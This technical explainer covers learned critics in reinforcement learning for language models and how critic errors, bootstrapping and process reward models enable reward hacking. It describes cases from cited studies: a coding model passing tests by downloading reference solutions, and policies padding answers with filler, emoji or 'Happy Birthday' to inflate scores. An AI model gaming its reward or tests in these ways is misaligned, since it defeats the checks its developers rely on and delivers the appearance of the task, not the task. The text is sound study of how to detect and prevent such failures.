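# Learned Value Functions as a Target for Reward Hacking

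## What a critic does in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Many of these programs contain two neural networks that learn together. The policy, or actor, chooses the actions. The critic, also called the value function or value model, predicts how much future reward the policy will collect. Its main use is to turn a delayed reward into feedback on each earlier action. Since the policy changes in response to that feedback, errors in the critic's predictions can affect the policy's behaviour.

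### States, actions and values

Suppose a language model is solving a mathematics problem. It writes its solution one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and a checking program marks only the final answer, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The *state* s is the problem together with everything the model has written so far. The *action* a is the next token (or, in some versions, the next segment of text). Adding it to the text gives the next state, s′, with no randomness. The *reward* r is the mark at the last step and 0 at every earlier step. The *policy* π(a | s) is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token.

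The *return* is the total reward from a given point to the end of the attempt. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter on these methods, gives it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With a single mark at the end there is little reason to discount, and *S3AC* (2026), a recent recipe for training reasoning models, sets γ to 1. The return is then just the final mark, and it is the same from every point in the attempt.

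The *state value* V(s) is the average return that the policy would obtain if it carried on from s many times over:

V(s) = E[ Gₜ | sₜ = s ]

In the example, this is the probability that this particular model, continuing as it usually does, reaches the right answer. A half-finished proof may have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.2 for a weak one. Shan and colleagues report that even GPT-5 estimated this probability poorly when it lacked information about the model that would finish the solution.

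The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same average with the first action fixed, and the *advantage* is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the model is at a state where it factorises an equation half the time and expands it the other half. Factorising leads to the right answer in 60% of continuations and expanding in 20%. Then V(s) is 0.4, the action values are 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. A positive advantage means only that the action does better than the policy's own average from that state. If a state's value is 0.02, a step that leaves a 5% chance of success has a positive advantage.

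### How the policy uses these numbers

Policy-gradient methods, the family that dominates language-model training, adjust the policy's parameters θ after each batch of attempts. Lambert gives their common form:

Δθ ∝ Ψₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and Ψ is a score for the action. A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely. The methods differ mainly in how they compute Ψ.

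The simplest score is the return. It is correct on average but very noisy, because one lucky right answer raises the probability of every token that came before it, including mistakes. Subtracting a *baseline*, a number that does not depend on the action, reduces the noise. With V(s) as the baseline, a right answer counts as +0.1 from a state worth 0.9 and +0.9 from a state worth 0.1. The advantage gives almost the lowest variance of any choice of Ψ, according to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), a study of simulated walking robots whose method was later used in language-model training. The true advantage is unknown, so the critic has to estimate it.

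A standard critic for a language model is itself a language model, except that its last layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. It learns by regression. The policy attempts a batch of problems, the checker marks the answers, and every partial solution along the way becomes a training example with the final mark as its label. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity to minimise as the average of

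(V̂(s) − R)²

where R is the reward that the attempt collected and V̂ (with a hat, to keep it apart from the true V) is the critic's prediction. A squared loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average label. If many attempts passed through one state and 40% of them succeeded, the best prediction there would be 0.4. But a partial solution of several hundred tokens almost never recurs exactly. Each state therefore supplies a single label, 0 or 1, and the critic can reach 0.4 only by generalising across states that resemble one another.

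The critic's target also moves, because every update to the policy changes the chances of success. Hou and colleagues blame this interdependence between critic and policy for most of the instability they saw, and they update the critic twice for each policy update. Since the critic is used only during training, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) gives it the reference answer or the grading rubric, which the policy is never given.

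### Bootstrapping and generalized advantage estimation

A trained critic makes it possible to score an action before the attempt is over. *Bootstrapping* means using the critic's prediction for a later state in place of the reward that actually followed. The basic quantity is the one-step error, or temporal-difference error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

In the middle of a solution, r is 0, so with γ = 1, δ is the change in the predicted chance of success after one more token. If the critic were exactly right, δ would be an unbiased estimate of the advantage.

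Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues, adds up the one-step errors from the current action onward and shrinks each later one by a further factor of γλ:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, only the first term remains, and the score depends on two neighbouring predictions. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus V̂(sₜ), so the critic serves only as a baseline.

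In an invented example of the difference, the model chooses a good substitution, simplifies, makes a sign error and states a wrong answer, so it gets a final mark of 0. Each step stands for a run of tokens, and the discount factor γ is 1.

| Step | Critic's prediction before the step | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses a substitution | 0.4 | +0.20 | +0.11 | −0.40 |
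| Simplifies | 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.18 | −0.60 |
| Makes a sign error | 0.7 | −0.40 | −0.55 | −0.70 |
| States a wrong answer | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

At λ = 1 every step counts as bad, because the attempt failed. At λ = 0 the sign error gets the largest penalty and the sound opening gets credit. Separating good steps from bad ones in this way is called credit assignment, and it is the main reason to use a critic. But the +0.20 for the substitution comes entirely from the critic. If the true chance of success after that step were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the correct value would have been −0.10, and training would make a harmful move more likely.

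Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the best-known actor-critic method for language models, combines a critic and generalized advantage estimation (GAE) with a clipping rule that limits how much one batch can change the policy.

### Reward hacking, estimation error and critic exploitation

This kind of training can fail in different ways that look alike from outside, because in each case the policy does something nobody wanted.

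*Reward hacking* comes from a fault in the reward. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines it as behaviour that raises the proxy reward, which training optimises, while lowering the true reward, which the designers would be happy to optimise. DeepLearning.AI reports in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* that during training, Z.ai's coding model GLM-5.2 sometimes passed its tests by fetching reference solutions from GitHub, and did so more often than its predecessor. This involves no critic error, because an accurate critic would correctly predict a high reward as soon as the download finished. Z.ai addressed the problem without changing the critic. A filter flagged suspect tool calls, a separate language model judged them, and the system answered the offending ones with dummy data.

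*Estimation error* is a gap between V̂(s) and V(s), and it can occur even when the reward is flawless. Researchers measure it against a Monte Carlo value estimate, which they get by running the policy several times from the same state and averaging the rewards. Shan and colleagues evaluated their critics this way. An estimation error may do no harm. If a critic's predictions are 0.1 too high everywhere, the differences between neighbouring states are still right, and so is δ at every step but the last. At the last step, the error lowers δ by the same amount for every possible token.

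For *critic exploitation* to occur, the critic has to overestimate the return that follows some actions relative to others, the update has to use those predictions, and training has to move the policy toward the overestimated actions although the reward does not favour them. Suppose that correct solutions early in training often contained the words "let me check". The critic might learn to raise its prediction by 0.2 whenever they appear, even where inserting them does not improve the answer. At λ = 0, the phrase then has an advantage of +0.2, and the policy writes it more often for as long as the error lasts. The matching fall in the prediction comes later in the attempt and lowers the advantage of later tokens instead. The checker gives no reward for the phrase, so someone who audited only the reward function would find nothing wrong with it.

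A critic can closely resemble a source of reward. A process reward model, like a critic, is a learned model that scores the intermediate steps of a solution, but its scores count as reward, so a policy that games them is hacking its reward. Shan and colleagues call such models highly susceptible to reward hacking. They describe value modelling as "resistant to reward hacking", arguing that value estimates act as a baseline and do not change the objective in expectation. This argument is sound for a critic used only as a baseline, but it does not cover bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic, which Schulman and colleagues showed biases the update whenever λ is below 1.

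### Why critics came back

PPO was the usual choice when reinforcement learning from human feedback first became popular, but its critic roughly doubles the memory that training needs, according to Hou and colleagues. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) adds that critics are prone to approximation errors. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three attempts out of eight are right, every token in the right ones gets an advantage of about +1.29 and every token in the wrong ones about −0.77. GRPO leaves the model no critic to exploit, but it does not assign credit within an attempt, and a group in which all attempts succeed or all fail contributes nothing to training. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu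 and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most open-source developers abandoned critics after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO.

Some researchers still saw a use for critics. In classical control problems such as simulated locomotion, *Learning Without Critics?* found that critic-free baselines did worse than PPO except on short tasks. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, argued for value functions in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*). He complained that a model that works through thousands of steps learns nothing until someone grades the final solution, whereas a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Patel cited the R1 paper's objection that the value of a half-finished line of reasoning may be too hard to learn. Sutskever thought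 this showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and he expected value functions to come into use. He conceded that anything they make possible can be done without them, "just more slowly".

Seven months later, one of the leading open-weight models went back to using a critic. In *GLM-5.2: Built for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Z.ai (2026) presented its new model on 17 June as built for long, messy coding work, and reported tests that included projects taking hours to tens of hours. Earlier GLM models were trained with GRPO. According to DeepLearning.AI, attempts at the new tasks ran so long that the team had to cut them into pieces, which made averaging over a group awkward, so the team switched to PPO, in which a critic judges each attempt separately. Hou and colleagues, whose method was used to train GLM-5.2, add that training on a group has to wait for the slowest attempt, by which time the policy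 has changed, and that some environments allow only one attempt per task. Z.ai kept the single-attempt method for its next model, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

In experiments on a smaller model, Hou and colleagues' method scored 97.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, against 93.5% for GRPO with the same stabilising changes. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it scored 29.8% against 27.0%. Replacing the critic with a running average of recent rewards for each problem lowered the mathematics score to 79.8%. The method's policy updates bootstrap substantially. Hou and colleagues set λ according to the length of the attempt. By the formula that Wei and colleagues give for this scheme, when the attempt is long, the real outcome carries only about 51% of the weight in the first token's advantage, and the other 49% comes through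 the critic's predictions.

How much a critic helps depends on how many attempts each update uses. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO across more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally led when batches were small, and GRPO caught up or overtook it as they grew. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342). These terminal results rest on a single training seed. The pattern fits Sutskever's concession, since the critic mostly saved samples in these runs. Long agent attempts take a lot of computing time to generate, so developers who train on them have the most reason to accept a critic and its errors.

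## When an error in the critic changes what the policy learns

A critic's errors can affect the policy only through its updates, and the size of the effect depends on how developers use the critic. They can subtract its prediction as a baseline, bootstrap from it, train the policy to maximize the critic's score, or use the critic's scores as reward, with each use exposing the policy more than the one before. When the critic serves only as a baseline, its errors cancel on average. When its scores are the reward, the policy can learn unintended behavior even if the critic is perfectly accurate.

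### Why a baseline cannot favour an action

Let b(s) be any number that depends on the state but not on the action. Subtracting it from the return changes the average update at s by −b(s) times the average of the gradient term, and that average is zero:

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇θ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇θ π(a | s) = ∇θ Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇θ 1 = 0

The first step holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity. The last holds because the action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. A policy cannot make every action more likely at once, so a bonus or penalty that is the same for all actions has no effect on average.

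Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability. A leads to success in 60% of attempts and B in 40%. A single parameter θ controls the choice, and raising it makes A more likely. The gradient term is then +0.5 when the policy picks A and −0.5 when it picks B, so the average update is

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − b) − 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.4 − b) = 0.05

The b cancels out on average, so the policy moves toward A at the same average rate whether b is 0.5 (the true value of the state), 0.9 or −100. But a bad baseline adds noise. With b at −100, each update is about a thousand times larger than the average it estimates, so training needs far more samples to find the right direction.

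Schulman and colleagues prove a more general version with two conditions. The baseline may depend on anything that happened before the action, but not on the action itself, and the rest of the score must be an unbiased estimate of the action value Q(s, a). The real return meets the second condition, so GAE with λ = 1 gives an unbiased update however inaccurate the critic is. PPO weakens the guarantee a little because it takes several steps on the same batch and its clipping rule discards some of the updates.

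Shan and colleagues base their claim that critics resist reward hacking on this theorem, and their case is strong. A process reward model usually stays fixed, so the policy can exploit a flaw in it throughout training. No action lets the policy exploit a flaw in a baseline, and the critic keeps learning as the policy changes. The argument applies to their own runs, in which they set λ to 1. If their critic had overrated every partial solution containing "let me check", the updates would have become noisier, but on average the error would not have made the phrase more common.

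### What an inaccurate baseline can still do

The theorem is about averages, and a training run sees only a limited sample. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, point out that with γ and λ both at 1, the advantages of two neighbouring tokens differ by exactly the change in the critic's prediction between them:

Âₜ − Âₜ₊₁ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Every token in a response shares the same final reward, so the critic alone determines which tokens get more credit than others. Wang and colleagues tested whether the critic's predictions rose and fell in line with Monte Carlo estimates of the chance of success, taken at fixed points along each response. A standard PPO critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one solution, the model followed a correct step with the false claim that x = 0 was the only answer. The Monte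 Carlo estimate fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

This does not contradict the theorem. Misplaced credit within one response cancels over all the actions the policy might have taken at each state. But partial solutions almost never recur, so the credit has to cancel across many different responses, and it does not fully cancel in a run of a few hundred updates. Wang and colleagues' alternative critic, which builds its prediction by adding a small change at every token, raised overall mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO on two base models.

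A baseline can also affect which policy training ends up with. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied bandit problems, in which the policy repeatedly picks one of a few options ("arms") and receives a reward immediately. Most of the experiments used natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so rare choices cause large jumps. In one problem, the good arm gave a reward of 1, the bad arm gave 0, and the baseline was −1. Subtracting the baseline gave both arms positive scores (2 and 1), so whichever arm the policy pulled became more likely. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs settled permanently on the bad arm. The paper calls this committal behaviour. A baseline above the typical reward instead makes the sampled action less likely, which keeps the policy exploring.

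To rule out noise as the explanation, they compared two baselines with the same variance, one 0.5 above the minimum-variance baseline and one 0.5 below it, on a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm, but some runs with the lower one ended on the arm that paid 0.7. They also proved that in a problem of this kind the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong arm, while a noisier baseline leads to the right one with certainty. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient converges to the best policy when the baseline is the exact state value, mainly because that baseline makes the updates less aggressive.

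An unbiased baseline can still do harm. A critic whose predictions are too low everywhere can make a policy commit early to whatever it happened to try. The proofs concern small bandits and a method that language-model developers rarely use, and ordinary policy gradient did better in the two-armed case. In that problem, any baseline between 0 and 1 was also enough to prevent this early commitment, and a critic that predicts a 0-or-1 score can easily be restricted to that range. Critic exploitation also requires an error that pulls the policy toward a particular overrated action, which this error does not do.

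### How bootstrapping lets the error through

When λ is below 1, the advantage includes the critic's predictions for later states. Those states depend on the action, so the predictions do not meet the conditions of the theorem.

Take actions A and B again, with true success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. The critic predicts 0.5 at the starting state, which is correct. It predicts 0.5 for the state that A leads to, slightly too low, and 0.9 for the state that B leads to, far too high. One step later the attempt ends and the checker gives its mark. With γ = 1, A's one-step errors are 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and then, on average, 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. B's are 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and then 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. GAE multiplies the later error by λ, which gives mean advantages of

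A: 0.1λ  B: 0.4 − 0.5λ

| λ | Mean advantage of A | Mean advantage of B | Action that training favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.10 | A |
| 0.95 | +0.095 | −0.075 | A |
| 2/3 | +0.067 | +0.067 | neither |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.15 | B |
| 0 | 0 | +0.40 | B |

Whenever λ is below 2/3, training favours the worse action. If nothing corrected the critic, the policy would drift toward B, and its success rate would fall from 50% to 40% even though the checker never made a mistake. More data would not help, because these figures are already averages. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise because it can lead an algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

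The critic overrates B's state by 0.5 and underrates A's by 0.1, which gives B a false lead of 0.6. This lead enters the advantage with weight 1 − λ, so the threshold is where 0.6(1 − λ) equals A's true lead of 0.2.

A λ of 0.95 looks safe in the table only because the attempt is short. In a long response, the final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and predictions for the states in between supply the other 99.4%. The effect of an error then depends on how long it lasts. If the critic misjudges the two branches in the same way for m tokens and is accurate after that, the false lead has a weight of 1 − λᵐ. At λ = 0.95 this weight passes one third when m reaches 8, so an overestimate that lasts eight tokens, perhaps half a dozen words, is enough to make B the favoured action.

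An arbitrary value function can be used in GAE without biasing the policy gradient only when λ = 1. At lower settings, the value function has to be accurate. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) stretches the baseline theorem too far by arguing that an arbitrary value function adds no bias. Its derivation correctly drops the prediction that GAE subtracts at the current state, but the predictions for later states remain in the multi-step returns, and their errors can differ between actions.

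Yuan and colleagues also report one of the clearest cases of critic error changing what a real language model learned. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with ordinary PPO, using λ = 0.95 and a rule-based checker that scored only the final answer. As soon as training began, the responses became much shorter and the scores fell. The checker did not reward short answers, so the researchers examined the advantages and found that they were too high, especially for tokens near the start.

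They traced this to how they had initialised the critic. Following common practice, they had copied it from a reward model, which learns to score only complete responses and tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. The critic therefore predicted more and more reward as a response went on, whatever the response contained. GAE treated each rise as progress and added up the rises over the following tokens.

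The claim that inflated early advantages led to shorter answers was argued rather than tested separately, but the fix supports it. When Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic on real outcomes from the frozen starting policy, answer length no longer collapsed. With this change and a second one to the critic's training targets, accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 5.6% to 41.9%. The critic's original error was large, systematic and present from the first step, and it harmed training immediately, without the policy searching for an obscure flaw.

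### The settings that language-model recipes use

The second change was to use two values of λ. GAE also supplies the targets from which the critic learns, and with λ below 1 those targets contain the critic's own earlier predictions. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic, so that it learns directly from the final mark, and kept 0.95 for the policy. *VAPO*, a later recipe from the same company, ByteDance (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), keeps λ at 1 for the critic and makes the policy's λ depend on the length l of the response:

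λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

For an 8,000-token response, this comes to 0.9975. Even this small difference from 1 has a large effect over thousands of tokens. The table shows how the final reward's weight in a token's advantage depends on the token's distance from the end.

| Recipe | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | 100 tokens from the end | 1,000 tokens from the end | 8,000 tokens from the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
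| Yuan and colleagues | 1 | 0.95 | 0.6% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| *VAPO* | 1 | 0.9975 | 78% | 8% | 0.0000002% |
| Shan and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In both ByteDance recipes, the training signal for most tokens in a long response comes almost entirely from the critic. In the scheme behind GLM-5.2, the real outcome still has about half the weight even at the first token.

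Developers accept this exposure to the critic's errors because it works better than the unbiased setting, λ = 1. Yuan and colleagues fixed the critic's λ at 1 and tried four values of the policy's λ. AIME accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Setting the policy's λ to 1 removed the critic's influence on the direction of the update, but the added noise hurt accuracy more than the reduced bias helped. *VAPO* reached 60 points on AIME 2024, against 50 for DAPO, a critic-free method trained from the same base model. It reached 11 without the initial training of the critic and 33 without the separate λ for the critic.

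These results are evidence against the idea that bootstrapping from a learned critic usually ends in exploitation. They also show that it is important to keep the critic tied to real outcomes. In these recipes, the final score has almost no direct effect on the training signal for early tokens. It affects them mainly through the critic, which must have learned from enough real outcomes to pass that information on.

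Some methods reintroduce the critic's influence in another way. *CVPO* (Jia, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the advantages of each response by a weight that depends on how much the critic's predictions vary along it. In its formula, a correct response counts for more when these predictions fluctuate more than usual for that problem. The fluctuation depends on the tokens that the policy wrote, so the baseline theorem does not cover the weight, even at λ = 1. Among equally correct solutions, training would favour those that make the critic's predictions fluctuate more. The weight cannot make a wrong answer count as right, which limits the harm, but a policy could still learn habits that the checker does not reward.

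### Climbing the critic's scores directly

In the methods described so far, the critic helps to score actions that the policy has actually tried. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC), two standard methods for controlling simulated robots, go further. Their critic estimates the action value Q(s, a) for any action, and the policy changes its action in whichever direction raises that estimate. For DDPG, whose policy outputs a single action π(s), the update is

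Δθ ∝ ∇ₐ Q̂(s, a) ∇θ π(s), evaluated at a = π(s)

The first factor is the slope of the critic's estimate as the action changes, for example when a motor pushes a little harder. The second is the change in the policy's parameters that would move the action in that direction. SAC uses the same principle and adds a bonus for keeping the policy random.

No real return appears in this update, so outcomes influence the policy only by changing the critic, and there is no λ to raise when the critic is unreliable. With the predictions from the example above (0.5 for A and 0.9 for B), the policy would move toward B at full strength until the critic's predictions were corrected. A language-model policy at λ = 0 is in a similar position, but it learns only about tokens that it sampled. A robot policy that follows the slope of Q̂ can arrive at an action that nobody has tried, whose estimated value comes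 entirely from generalisation.

### Paying critic scores as reward

Training is most exposed to errors in the critic when the critic's scores are added to the reward. A natural way to do this is to add V(s) at every step, which rewards the policy for being in a promising position. But this reward is flawed even if the critic is perfect. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem and keeps that chance for as long as it writes harmless filler. Each filler step then adds 0.6 to the reward, so twenty of them add 12, while the right answer adds 1.

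Paying for changes in V avoids this. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues proved a result about what they called reward shaping, which Schulman and colleagues restate. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward r with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the rewards form a telescoping sum in which the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. If the potential is 0 once the attempt is over, what remains is the original return minus Φ at the starting state. Every attempt at the same problem has the same amount subtracted, so the best policy stays the best, however inaccurate Φ may be. Filler that leaves the potential unchanged adds no reward, and if a phrase raises the potential by 0.2, the later rewards total 0.2 less. This depends on the potential being 0 at the end. If the designer also rewards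 the potential of the finished text, the policy has an incentive to finish with something that the critic overrates.

Schulman and colleagues use the same result to interpret GAE, which is the sum of these shaped rewards, with V̂ as the potential and an additional discount of λ per step. This explains what went wrong with action B. Its shaped reward was 0.4 when the critic's prediction jumped to 0.9, followed by an average of −0.5 one step later. At λ = 1, the later loss counts in full and the sum is −0.1. At lower values of λ, the loss is discounted and offsets less of the initial gain.

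Process reward models show what happens when developers use the scores themselves as the reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such a model can learn either whether a step is correct in itself or how much the step contributes to reaching the right answer. A model that learns the second is close to being a critic.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a critic-like model of this kind to score each step of a solution. To label a step for its training data, they had a language model complete the solution from that point eight times, and counted the step as correct if any attempt succeeded. They then used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and adding the first model's score at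 each step. Before PPO, the model solved 24.9% of the test problems. Training with rewards for correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When the step scores were added, it fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

The model had learned to pad its answers. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it produced steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and later steps that consisted of one word or an emoji. The total reward was 146, while a right answer was worth 5. The process reward model rated some of the late steps as poor, at only 0.12 or 0.13, but any score above zero still made it worthwhile to add another step.

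Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. One subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so good steps get no reward and bad steps get a negative one. The other rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. These rewards also telescope when summed, but in the opposite direction from potential-based shaping, and the first step's score remains in the total. This second remedy limits how much reward the policy can get from the process reward model but doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Both remedies stopped the collapse. Together they brought accuracy to 31.4%, less than a point above training on right answers alone.

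Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found the same weakness in a process reward model trained on human judgments of whether each step was correct. The model had the best published average on a benchmark for locating the first error in a solution, but when they used the sum of its scores as the return, training collapsed by training step 25. The model gave its highest scores to steps that contained thinking about the problem, so the policy learned to produce such steps without ever solving it. Cheng and colleagues then defined the return as the lowest score among the remaining steps, so extra steps could no longer raise it. The average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 49.3, about the same as with a checker.

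The new rule only postponed the hacking. Around step 270, the process scores kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. This happened in every run that relied on process scores alone. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step from the text so far, with no information about whether more will follow, and it gave these responses high scores.

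A baseline caused another failure in the same experiments. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average score per step from every step of a response. The total subtracted then grew with the number of steps, which the policy controls. The baseline therefore depended on the policy's actions, so the theorem no longer applied, and the policy learned to write its whole solution as one very long step.

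Their most effective remedy was to bring back some outcome rewards, using known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and process scores for all 8,000. Training remained stable, and the average rose to 53.3, higher than with either kind of reward alone. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, still lists reasoning without solving, meaningless repetition and overly short steps among the common forms of reward hacking.

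## Why maximising a learned estimate selects its errors

When a program picks the action that a critic rates highest, that action may rank first because it is good or because the critic happened to overrate it. The chosen action's predicted value is therefore too high on average, even if the critic's errors average out to zero for each action. The earlier example assumed that the critic overrated the worse of actions A and B, and selection explains why such overestimates are so common.

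### How noise becomes overestimation

Take a set of options that are all worth exactly 0. A critic estimates each one with an independent error from the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two options, the winning estimate is

max(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ + e₂)/2 + |e₁ − e₂|/2

The first part averages 0. The second is half the distance between the two errors, which is never negative and averages 1/√π, or about 0.56. If a program picks the option with the higher estimate, that estimate will therefore average 0.56, although the option's true value is 0. The average overestimate rises to 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It grows slowly with the number of options but in direct proportion to the size of the errors, so halving the errors reduces it more than cutting 1,000 options to 100.

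Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. For three equally good projects with standard normal errors, they calculated an expected disappointment of 0.85, meaning that the chosen project's estimate exceeds its true value by that much on average. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, because a clearly better project is usually chosen for its true value rather than its error. Smith and Winkler corrected their figures for this reduction in 2007, but the pattern remained the same.

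The curse is worse when the critic's estimates are more accurate for some options than for others. Suppose one action is worth 0 and the critic estimates it exactly. Ten unfamiliar actions are each worth −0.5, and the critic's estimates of them have independent standard normal errors. Each unfamiliar action has a 31% chance of being estimated above 0, and there is a 97.5% chance that at least one will be. A program that picks the highest estimate will therefore almost always choose a worse action, because the critic's estimates of the unfamiliar actions are inaccurate.

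The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate toward a typical value, with less reliable estimates shrunk more. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recounts that Smith and Winkler derive this remedy from a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A critic trained on real outcomes does some of this shrinking automatically, because with enough data it learns to predict the average outcome of states it doesn't distinguish. If 80% of the partial solutions it scores at 0.8 succeed, and its other scores are equally accurate, then the highest-scoring of several fresh attempts will on average do as well as its score predicts. This is a good reason to doubt that the curse always applies at full strength. But it holds only for attempts like those the critic was trained on, and a policy trained on the critic's scores gradually produces different ones.

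### How Q-learning builds the error into its targets

Thirteen years before the effect had its name, Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, described it in Q-learning. This method has no separate actor. The program learns action values, and its policy is to take the action with the highest one. After each step it moves its estimate Q̂(s, a) toward the target

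r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ in the next state. The critic therefore learns from the winner's inflated estimate. Thrun and Schwartz assumed that n actions were equally good and that the errors were spread evenly between −ε and ε. The target is then too high by an average of γε(n − 1)/(n + 1), which for five actions is two thirds of ε before discounting. They expected the effect to be strong in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and weak in games where few moves are any good.

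Bootstrapping passes the overestimate backwards. Suppose that every state offers ten equally good actions and that the network adds a fresh error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each estimate. If the estimates at one state are too high by b on average, the estimates one step earlier are too high by

γ(b + 0.154)

because the maximum adds 0.154 (a tenth of 1.54) each time. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that starts out unbiased is too high by 0.15 after one such step and 0.30 after two, and the bias levels off only at about 15. Errors of a tenth of a point have then grown 150-fold.

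Thrun and Schwartz saw something similar in a simulated robot that received 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision. No return could exceed 1, but with one type of network the learned values were often too high by 10 or more. Even with the type of approximator that worked best, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. Under unfavourable assumptions, they expected Q-learning to fail on a path of 60 steps with five actions once the network's errors exceeded 0.00943, less than 1% of the reward at the goal.

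*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) points out that a uniform overestimate would do no harm, but that in practice overestimates differ between states and actions, so bootstrapping spreads false information about which states are better. The paper also shows that if all m actions are equally good and the errors average to zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whether or not the errors are random. In one demonstration, van Hasselt et al. fitted curves to exact values, and the highest curve still lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve, which passed through every data point, overestimated more between the points.

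PPO's critics are less exposed to this problem because their targets are computed from actions the policy took, without taking a maximum. The policy can still select for the critic's errors when PPO's λ is below 1, because it comes to visit overrated states more often. This selection is weaker than a maximum over all actions, since each update is small and covers only tokens the policy sampled.

### Choosing with one estimate and judging with another

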